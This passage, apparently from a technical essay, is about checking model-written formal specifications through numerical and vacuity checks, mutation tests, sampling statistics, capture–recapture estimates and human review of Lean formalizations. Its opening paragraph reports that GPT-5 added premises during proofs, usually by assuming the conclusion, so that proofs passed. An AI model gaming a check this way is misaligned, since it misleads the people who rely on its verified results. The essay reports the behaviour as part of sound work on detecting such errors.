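Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) found a similar limit in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, where models translated the premises and conclusion of logic puzzles into Lean, then tried to prove the conclusion. Comparing the two stages revealed that GPT-5 added premises during the proof in 107 of 909 runs, usually by assuming the conclusion. The comparison could not reveal DeepSeek-R1's errors, because that model mistranslated premises at the start and then kept to its translation. In one puzzle, a premise gave the place where a competitor won, and the conclusion concerned the event held there. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the premise as if it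 named the event, so the proof succeeded and the comparison showed no change.

### Calculations that no model can talk its way past

Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, used mechanical checks to formalize part of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a reference work from the US standards agency NIST. Their numerical check turns a Lean statement into a calculation and compares both sides of an equation at sample points. One entry relates the gamma function, which extends factorials to other numbers, to the sine:

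Γ(s)Γ(1 − s) = π / sin(πs)

At s = 0.5, both sides equal π, or about 3.14. If the author model wrote sin(s) instead of sin(πs), the right-hand side would be about 6.55 and the check would fail, even if every available model had learned the wrong formula, because the value of the gamma function does not depend on a model's training.

The vacuity check looks for assumptions that contradict each other. It replaces the conclusion of a proved theorem with an arbitrary one and tests whether the proof still works. If it does, the proof probably rests on a contradiction. One entry concerns the complex zeros of a function, listed in order of absolute value. The Lean version required their real parts to keep increasing, which is impossible for a complete list of these zeros. Every model-based method in the study accepted the statement, and only the vacuity check exposed the error.

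The full method combines these two checks with a direct judgment by GPT-5.5 and a blind translation by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which GPT-5.5 also judges. Any of the four can block a statement. The table compares the full method with a single judgment by GPT-5.5.

| Statements | Accepted but wrong: GPT-5.5 alone | Accepted but wrong: all checks | Correct but rejected: GPT-5.5 alone | Correct but rejected: all checks |
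|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 15.7% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 45.1% |
| Graduate mathematics | 4.4% | 1.9% | 11.4% | 38.4% |
| Undergraduate mathematics | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 14.7% |

The first two numeric columns give shares of the accepted statements, and the last two give shares of the statements labelled correct. Part of the improvement comes from having more chances to object, which also explains the extra rejections. Some of those rejections were justified, because some statements labelled correct turned out to be faulty.

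The numerical check was the most precise part of the method. Alone, it caught 85 of the 204 faulty undergraduate statements and 35 of the 106 faulty graduate ones. It also flagged 41 graduate statements labelled correct, and experts found a real defect in every one. Most of these were accurate translations of textbook-style claims that were themselves false. Approving such a translation is not a false acceptance in the sense used here, because the translation is faithful. But the check found a mistake in the requirement, which comparing the requirement with the specification could not reveal.

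For software, the numerical check has a more basic limitation, because no calculation can determine what the customer wants. A contract that accepts ratings from 2 to 9 is right or wrong only for a particular customer, while an equation about the gamma function is true or false whatever its author intended. The check is most useful where a specification contains facts from mathematics or physics, such as a formula for distance or a conversion between units.

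Even in mathematics, a true statement may not be the one the author was supposed to write. If a formula should hold for complex numbers but the Lean version covers only real ones, the Lean version will pass at every sample point. Mei and Douglas describe this as a common failure. The numerical check also cannot handle definitions, limits or infinite sums, and it relies on someone matching each Lean function with the right function in a numerical library. If a model bases that match on the author's misconception, the calculation may repeat the error.

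*ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested another set of mechanical checks, which looked for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions in 1,527 labelled Lean statements, nearly all written by models. The checks flagged 47 statements and were wrong about only two, but they found just 5% of the unfaithful statements. That share rose to 8% when unnecessary assumptions also counted as a warning. A model judge, Qwen3.5-122B, found 87%, though with more false alarms. Most of the errors the checks missed were statements that were true and free of contradictions but did not match the requirement.

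The numerical check in the other study covered many more statements, probably because it can evaluate real and complex functions that Lean's random testing cannot. In both studies, a statement flagged by a mechanical check nearly always deserved attention, but the lack of a flag was little evidence that the statement was correct. Che and colleagues also let the evidence from their checks overrule the model judge. This changed only seven verdicts, five of them for the better, because the judge had already rejected most of the flagged statements.

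### Mutants and test cases

A mutation test makes small changes to a specification and reruns the verifier on the same code. If the code still passes after a change, the specification may be too weak to distinguish right behaviour from wrong. Maji applied this test to every specification on which the two models agreed, and found one that no patient could satisfy. But all 54 specifications from the two GPT-4.1-mini roles passed the test, which also found no fault when both models worked from the same extracted conditions.

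Passing the mutation test is weak evidence that a contract is correct, as the rating contract shows. The contract and the code both allow only 2 to 9. Verification fails if the contract's lower limit is changed to include 1 or if the limits are removed, so the contract passes the test. But verification also fails if the contract is changed to the faithful version, which includes both 1 and 10, so the test would count the correct specification as another rejected mutant.

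A test case is more informative if its answer comes from someone who knows what the program should do. The table below applies several checks to three errors from earlier sections. The entries follow from how the checks work, and no study has measured them.

| Check | The author writes the wrong slice in `remove_front` | Every model reads "between 1 and 10" as excluding the ends | Every model misreads the Lean clause `i < n → A ↔ B` |
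|---|---|---|---|
| Blind translation and a judge | Exposes it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Translation there and back | Misses it if the translations are accurate | Misses it | Misses it |
| Two formalizations of the requirement | Exposes it unless both contain the slip | Misses it | Misses it |
| Search for any output that meets the specification | Misses it | Misses it | Exposes it, because there is none |
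| Tests with answers from the author model | Exposes it | Misses it | Exposes it |
| Tests with answers from the customer | Exposes it | Exposes it if a test uses 1 or 10 | Exposes it |

Tests written by the author model are therefore worth running. Whoever wrote `remove_front` presumably knew that removing the first element of 7, 8, 9 leaves 8, 9. The Lean clause rejects every output, so testing that one correct answer reveals the slip. Such tests miss errors only where the model's expected output is wrong, but a reviewer from the same family is also most likely to miss errors there.

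Tests from outside the family fill some of that gap. Agarwal and colleagues used hidden contest tests, which exposed faults in 49 specifications that the author model had approved in its own review. Most new software has no such tests. A team might instead take expected answers from the program that the new one will replace, from past decisions, or from worked examples in a law or standard. Each source has its own errors. For example, the old program may contain the fault that the customer wants to fix.

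Someone also has to choose the right inputs, and formalizing the requirement twice can help with that. If one formula includes 10 and the other does not, the solver can produce 10 as a difference, and the team can ask the customer whether 10 is a valid rating. That takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of formal languages. But if both formulas exclude 10, the solver finds no difference at 10 and gives the team no reason to ask about it.

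## How much must people check by hand?

If every available model reads "between 1 and 10" as excluding both ends, no model reviewer will object to a contract with the same mistake. A person who knows what the customer wants can still catch it, but only by reading a specification that no model has questioned. Reading every specification would use up much of the time the models save, so teams read a sample. The sample reveals errors in the specifications they read and lets them estimate how many remain in the rest. Most of the evidence below on how well people read specifications comes from Lean. The evidence on combining people with models comes from code review and specifications that no verifier checks.

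### Specifications that no model disputes

Having people read only the specifications that models reject or disagree about saves work, but it misses errors that all the models accept. Suppose two reviewers from one model family examine 1,000 specifications, 50 of which are wrong. At least one reviewer objects to each of 100 specifications, including 30 of the wrong ones, and both accept the other 900, including 20 wrong ones. A person who reads only the 100 that drew objections can find at most 30 of the 50 wrong specifications.

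Suppose the model family also has a misconception that makes another 60 of the accepted specifications wrong. The person still reads the same 100 specifications and finds the same 30 errors, but the number of wrong accepted specifications has risen from 20 to 80. A random sample of 300 accepted specifications would contain about 7 wrong ones in the first case and 27 in the second.

Published error rates can have the same gap. Of the Lean translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, Zhang and colleagues reviewed only those that GPT-5.2 had rejected. The errors they found amount to 0.5% and 1.4% of the compiling translations, respectively. Both figures are minimums because the review left out the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, about 189 from each model. For either model, reading a random 59 of these and finding no errors would have made an error rate above 5% among the 189 unlikely.

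Reading rejected specifications also becomes less productive as authors improve. Zhang and colleagues consider a judge that misses 10% of errors and rejects 10% of faithful specifications. They calculate that 79% of its rejections are correct when the author is wrong 30% of the time, but only 8% when the author is wrong 1% of the time.

### What a clean sample proves

If a share p of the accepted specifications is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 299, that chance is just under 5%. A team that reads 299 accepted specifications and finds nothing wrong can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are wrong. The table gives the sample sizes needed for other limits.

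| Errors found in the sample | To show a rate below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| One | 93 | 473 | about 4,740 |

The required sample hardly depends on how many specifications there are. Reading 299 is enough for a collection of 3,000 or 3 million, though a 1% error rate in 3 million still means 30,000 wrong specifications. The team has to fix the sample size in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good invalidates the limit. The result applies only to the process that produced the sample, so the team needs a new sample if it changes the author model or the prompt, or adds a new kind of requirement.

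If the reader does find errors, the sample gives a range for the true error rate. Wang and colleagues found 22 faulty problems among 300, which puts the true rate at roughly 5% to 11%. That count includes faulty programs, and the 14 specification errors alone suggest a rate of about 3% to 8%.

We can also use the sample to estimate how many of the 2,737 problems that nobody read still contain errors. Proofs had already exposed some errors throughout the collection, which the researchers repaired, but nine of the 300 problems contained a specification error that only the reader found. If the 300 are typical, about 80 of the unread problems still contain an error of this kind, with a plausible range of about 40 to 150. Wang and colleagues do not give this estimate, but they say that a sample of the unread problems needs to be reviewed.

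### Reading more where an error costs more

A simple random sample is as likely to include a given specification for a page layout as one for a bank transfer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accepted specifications control payments, the other 900 are routine, and a team has time to read 300. The table shows how many errors could remain if the team finds none.

| How the team chooses the 300 | Payment specifications read | Errors that could remain there | Routine specifications read | Errors that could remain there |
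|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | about 30 | up to 8 | about 270 | up to 8 |
| All payments, then routine ones at random | 100 | 0 | 200 | up to 11 |

The limits hold at 95% confidence for each group, provided the reader never overlooks an error. Reading all the payment specifications removes uncertainty where it matters most but slightly increases it elsewhere.

The team must then weight the results. If it finds four errors in the 100 payment specifications and two in the 200 routine ones, the raw rate is 6 in 300, or 2%. That is too high because the sample overrepresents payment specifications. The routine rate of 1% implies nine errors among all 900 routine specifications, so the estimate for the whole collection is 13 in 1,000, or 1.3%.

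Teams can also read more of the material that is new to the models. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested review agents on 1,000 changes that had each introduced a known bug into an open-source program. The agents did worse on large changes and on bugs that were not visible in the changed lines alone. Their performance fell by up to 25.5% on two large company repositories, where 23% of bugs were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46% in the open-source programs. By analogy, requirements that depend on a company's own documents should probably make up a larger share of the sample.

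Guesses about where errors lie can be wrong. The errors in *AuXSpec*, for example, were not concentrated in the hard problems. People should therefore check some randomly chosen specifications from every group, including the one that seems safest.

### Estimating the errors that nobody has found

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population. The same method, capture–recapture, works for errors. Two people read the same specifications separately. If the first finds n₁ errors, the second finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, then:

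estimated total = n₁n₂ / m

Suppose the first reader finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and they have six in common. The second reader found half of the errors the first reader found, so presumably also found about half of all errors, which makes the total about 20. Together they found 16, so about four remain.

This works only if finding an error is independent for the two readers. Suppose instead that there are 40 errors, half of them plain and half subtle, and that the readers' chances of finding an error depend on its type:

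| Type | Errors | Chance that a given reader finds it | Found by each reader | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20 | 80% | 16 | 12.8 |
| Subtle | 20 | 10% | 2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 40 | – | 18 | 13 |

The estimate is 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25. The readers have found 23 different errors, so only about two seem to remain, when in fact there are 17. In general, if N is the true total, p₁ and p₂ are the readers' average chances of finding an error, and c is the covariance of those chances across errors, the estimate comes out near:

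N × p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + c)

A positive covariance makes the estimate too low. It arises because some items are hard for everyone, which is also why Eckhardt and Lee's separate authors fail together. Two reviewers from one model family are a particularly bad choice for this method. If both find exactly the same 18 errors, the estimate is 18 and no errors seem to remain, but none of the three counts includes errors that neither reviewer can see.

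The benchmark by Yang and colleagues can be used to test capture–recapture because its total number of bugs is known. People caught 500 of its 1,000 bugs in the original code review and found the other 500 only later. The best agent, built on Claude Opus 5, caught 719, including 398 of the 500 that people had caught in review. From these counts, capture–recapture estimates a total of 903 bugs. People and the agent together caught 821, so the method predicts that 82 remain, but the true number is 179. Even with people and a model, which are presumably less alike than two models, the bugs caught overlapped so much that the estimate missed more than half of those remaining.

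*AuXSpec* provides the counts for formal specifications. The human reader found 12 specification errors. Attempts to prove that each specification's two forms agree exposed five, three of which the reader also found. The formula gives 12 × 5 / 3 = 20 errors in total, which would leave six undiscovered. This estimate is fragile. It would have been about 16 if the reader had found one more of the errors that the proof attempts exposed, and about 28 if the reader had found one fewer.

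The figure of 20 also assumes that the reader catches 60% of the errors that remain, which can't be tested from the counts. The 60% comes from the five errors that proofs exposed, of which the reader found three. After the repairs, every specification has an equivalence proof, so any remaining error must be of a kind that such a proof can't expose. The two errors the reader missed involved misleading notation and the behaviour of rounded decimal numbers. A reader might do better on misreadings of the requirement, or might share the misreading and do worse.

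### Correcting many verdicts with a few labels

A model can judge 10,000 specifications cheaply, but its verdicts are biased. People can measure the bias on a small random sample and correct the total, an approach that statisticians call prediction-powered inference. The simplest version is:

estimated error rate = model's rejection rate on everything + (people's rejection rate on the sample − model's rejection rate on the sample)

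Suppose the model rejects 5% of 10,000 items. People label 400 of the 10,000 and find 8% wrong, but the model rejected only 4.5% of those 400. The model's rejection rate was 3.5 points too low on the sample, so adding 3.5 points to the original 5% gives a corrected error rate estimate of 8.5%.

A shared misconception doesn't bias this estimate, because the 400 include specifications the model accepted. If people had labelled only the rejected ones, they would have found false alarms but no missed errors, and the correction could only have lowered the estimate.

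Shared misconceptions make the model's verdicts less useful. Let ρ be the correlation between the model's verdicts and the human labels. If the model has judged far more specifications than people have labelled, the best-weighted version of the correction needs 1 − ρ² times as many human labels as an estimate from human labels alone, for the same precision. A judge that accepts nearly everything has a ρ close to zero and saves almost no labelling.

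Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved in 2025 that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, correcting its verdicts with human labels can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half. Suppose the writing model gets 10% of its specifications wrong, and the judge gets 10% of its verdicts wrong. At best, the judge catches every error, and all its mistakes are false alarms. It then rejects 20% of the specifications, half of them wrongly. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the correct ones, ρ², is 0.44, so the team still needs 56% of the human labels it would need without the judge. If the judge also misses errors, as it will when it shares the writing model's misconceptions, the saving is smaller.

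In the Verus study described earlier, GPT-5.3-Codex judged specifications better than it wrote them. 86% of its verdicts were correct, compared with 64% of its specifications. The ceiling therefore does not apply, but the counts give a ρ² of 0.47. At that value, 300 human labels with the correction would be as useful as about 570 without it, which helps but does not replace human reading.

Another method works backwards from the judge's known error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's rates of true and false positives into the estimate, and can use different rates for different parts of the material. In the simplest form of this idea, if a judge rejects a share r of all specifications, misses a share m of the errors and rejects a share f of the faithful ones, the author's error rate is:

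e = (r − f) / (1 − m − f)

For r = 10%, m = 25% and f = 8%, this gives e = 3%. If f is really 6%, e is 5.8%, so overstating the false alarm rate by two percentage points nearly halves the estimate. The miss rate must also be measured on the author model's own errors, or the estimate of e may be too low.

### How reliable are the readers?

All these calculations treat the human verdict as correct, but experts often disagree. On Zhang and colleagues' random sample of Lean translations, pairs of reviewers agreed in 76% to 91% of cases. On translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected, they agreed in only 70% to 75%. After adjusting for chance, their agreement on the rejected translations was between 0.12 and 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement. The adjusted figures are low partly because most of these translations were wrong, so reviewers would often have agreed by chance.

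A majority of three human reviewers can also be wrong. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, flagged four of 12 rejected translations that most of the reviewers had judged faithful, and Lean confirmed two of the flags. One of the faulty translations had dropped the condition a ≤ b, without which the statement is false.

Reviewers agreed more when they had to support each reported error with an input that the specification wrongly admits, which others could then check. In a separate check of 100 specifications written by the *AuXSpec* models, two reviewers read 20 of the same ones and agreed on all 20, including two errors. But 20 is a small sample, and both reviewers may have missed the same errors.

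Readers miss some errors, so a sample in which they find none puts a looser limit on the true error rate. The *AuXSpec* reader caught only 60% of the errors that proofs exposed. At that catch rate, 299 readings that find no errors limit the true error rate to about 1.7% instead of 1%. A team can estimate its own readers' catch rate by mixing in specifications with known errors, preferably errors the author model actually made.

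Readers may also follow a model's verdict, as the expert who saw the judges' scores in the earlier Lean study may have done. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which experienced developers who saw AI-written code reviews reported more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. The AI reviews had drawn their attention to particular places in the code. Readers in a spot check should therefore work without seeing the model's verdict. In *AuXSpec*, the reviewers of the 100 specifications could not see which model had written each one or what the judge had decided.

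Most of the expense is the reader's time. At 20 minutes per specification, reading 299 would take about 100 hours. At $60 an hour, each reading would cost $20, whereas Wang and colleagues spent an average of $0.65 on model calls to produce each problem's specification and program. But the team pays for the sample only once per process, so the cost per specification falls as the process produces more of them.

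### What people and models catch together

Human reading is most valuable where it finds what models miss. In the code-review benchmark, people and the best agent together caught 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 71.9% for the agent alone. People caught 36% of the bugs the agent missed and 55% of those it found, so their strengths only partly overlapped. People were relatively better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, and agents at spotting severe bugs and reliability problems.

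Yang and colleagues calculated the 82.1% by adding the agent's catches to those in the original human reviews, not by observing people working with agents. The share caught by people alone is 50% by design, because half the bugs came from those reviews and half from later repairs. The benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet, so both shares may be too high for bugs in general. It also counts a catch if it appears anywhere in the agent's top five comments, and it does not penalize mistaken objections.

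The agent built on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, caught 47.7% of the bugs, and the one built on Claude Opus 5, released in July, caught 71.9%. As agents catch more, fewer bugs are left for people to find, and they need to check a larger sample to measure what remains.

*Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (Gathani, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model judgments of specifications. The specifications describe business analyses, such as what happens to profit if marketing costs rise by 15%. A program turns them into interactive charts without a verifier checking them, so a missing condition leads to a plausible but wrong chart. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 1,215 specifications, of which 52% were correct.

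When models had to say whether a specification contained an error, they agreed with the majority of three people 64% of the time. They flagged 64% of the specifications, while people flagged 44%. If these figures are right, the models missed about 18% of the specifications that people flagged, and 43% of the models' flags were false alarms. The published chance-adjusted agreement is 0.218, but the percentages imply about 0.30, so at least one of the figures may be a mistake or an average over different groups.

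Gathani and colleagues conclude that models can screen specifications but people should diagnose the errors. After people had identified the type of each error, the models' repairs raised the share of correct specifications to 80%. Some repairs introduced new errors in neighbouring parts of the specification, so a repaired specification needs another reading. People made mistakes too. The models were right in 17 of the 119 cases where they and people disagreed about what kind of analysis a question called for.

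### Who read the largest theorems?

In a formal proof, people need to check only the statement and the definitions it uses, because Lean checks the rest. This check is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic formalized in September 2026. The statement takes a few lines and uses definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts have checked. The proof has 13 million lines, according to Xena.

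Even a short statement can be wrong. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that omits the requirement that the numbers be positive. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. The statement still compiles, although it is false and no proof of it can compile.

Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, examined some of the proof's intermediate results. One AI agent compared them with the published papers, and a second checked the first agent's report against the papers and the code. Several results were narrower than their published counterparts or used different definitions, but the audit established no mathematical error. These differences matter to anyone who wants to reuse the results, but they can't make the final theorem false, because Lean has checked every step leading to it.

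The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is much harder to check. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, under human direction, wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The file with the final statement imports more than 250,000 lines, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that determine the theorem's meaning. In November 2026, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list.

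According to Xena, the proof itself is the best evidence that the statement is right. If a wrong definition had removed a group from the list, the claim that the list is complete would be false and could not be proved. But an unnecessary extra entry would leave that claim true, so a proof of completeness alone could not reveal it. An open problem has no proof to provide this evidence. The Hodge conjecture is one such problem, and a proposed Lean statement of it relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions.

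Projects of this size may also use models for review. In *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2*, Testa (2026) suggests having different AI agents review AI-written code, because human reviews "will be at a premium". If the agents share a misconception about a definition, they may all approve it.

A spot check is also not enough for a single theorem that depends on all its definitions. If each of the 26 definitions of sporadic groups had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 23%, so someone has to read them all. Even at 100 lines an hour, an expert could read the 5,600 lines in under two weeks of full-time work, less time than the agents took to write the proof.
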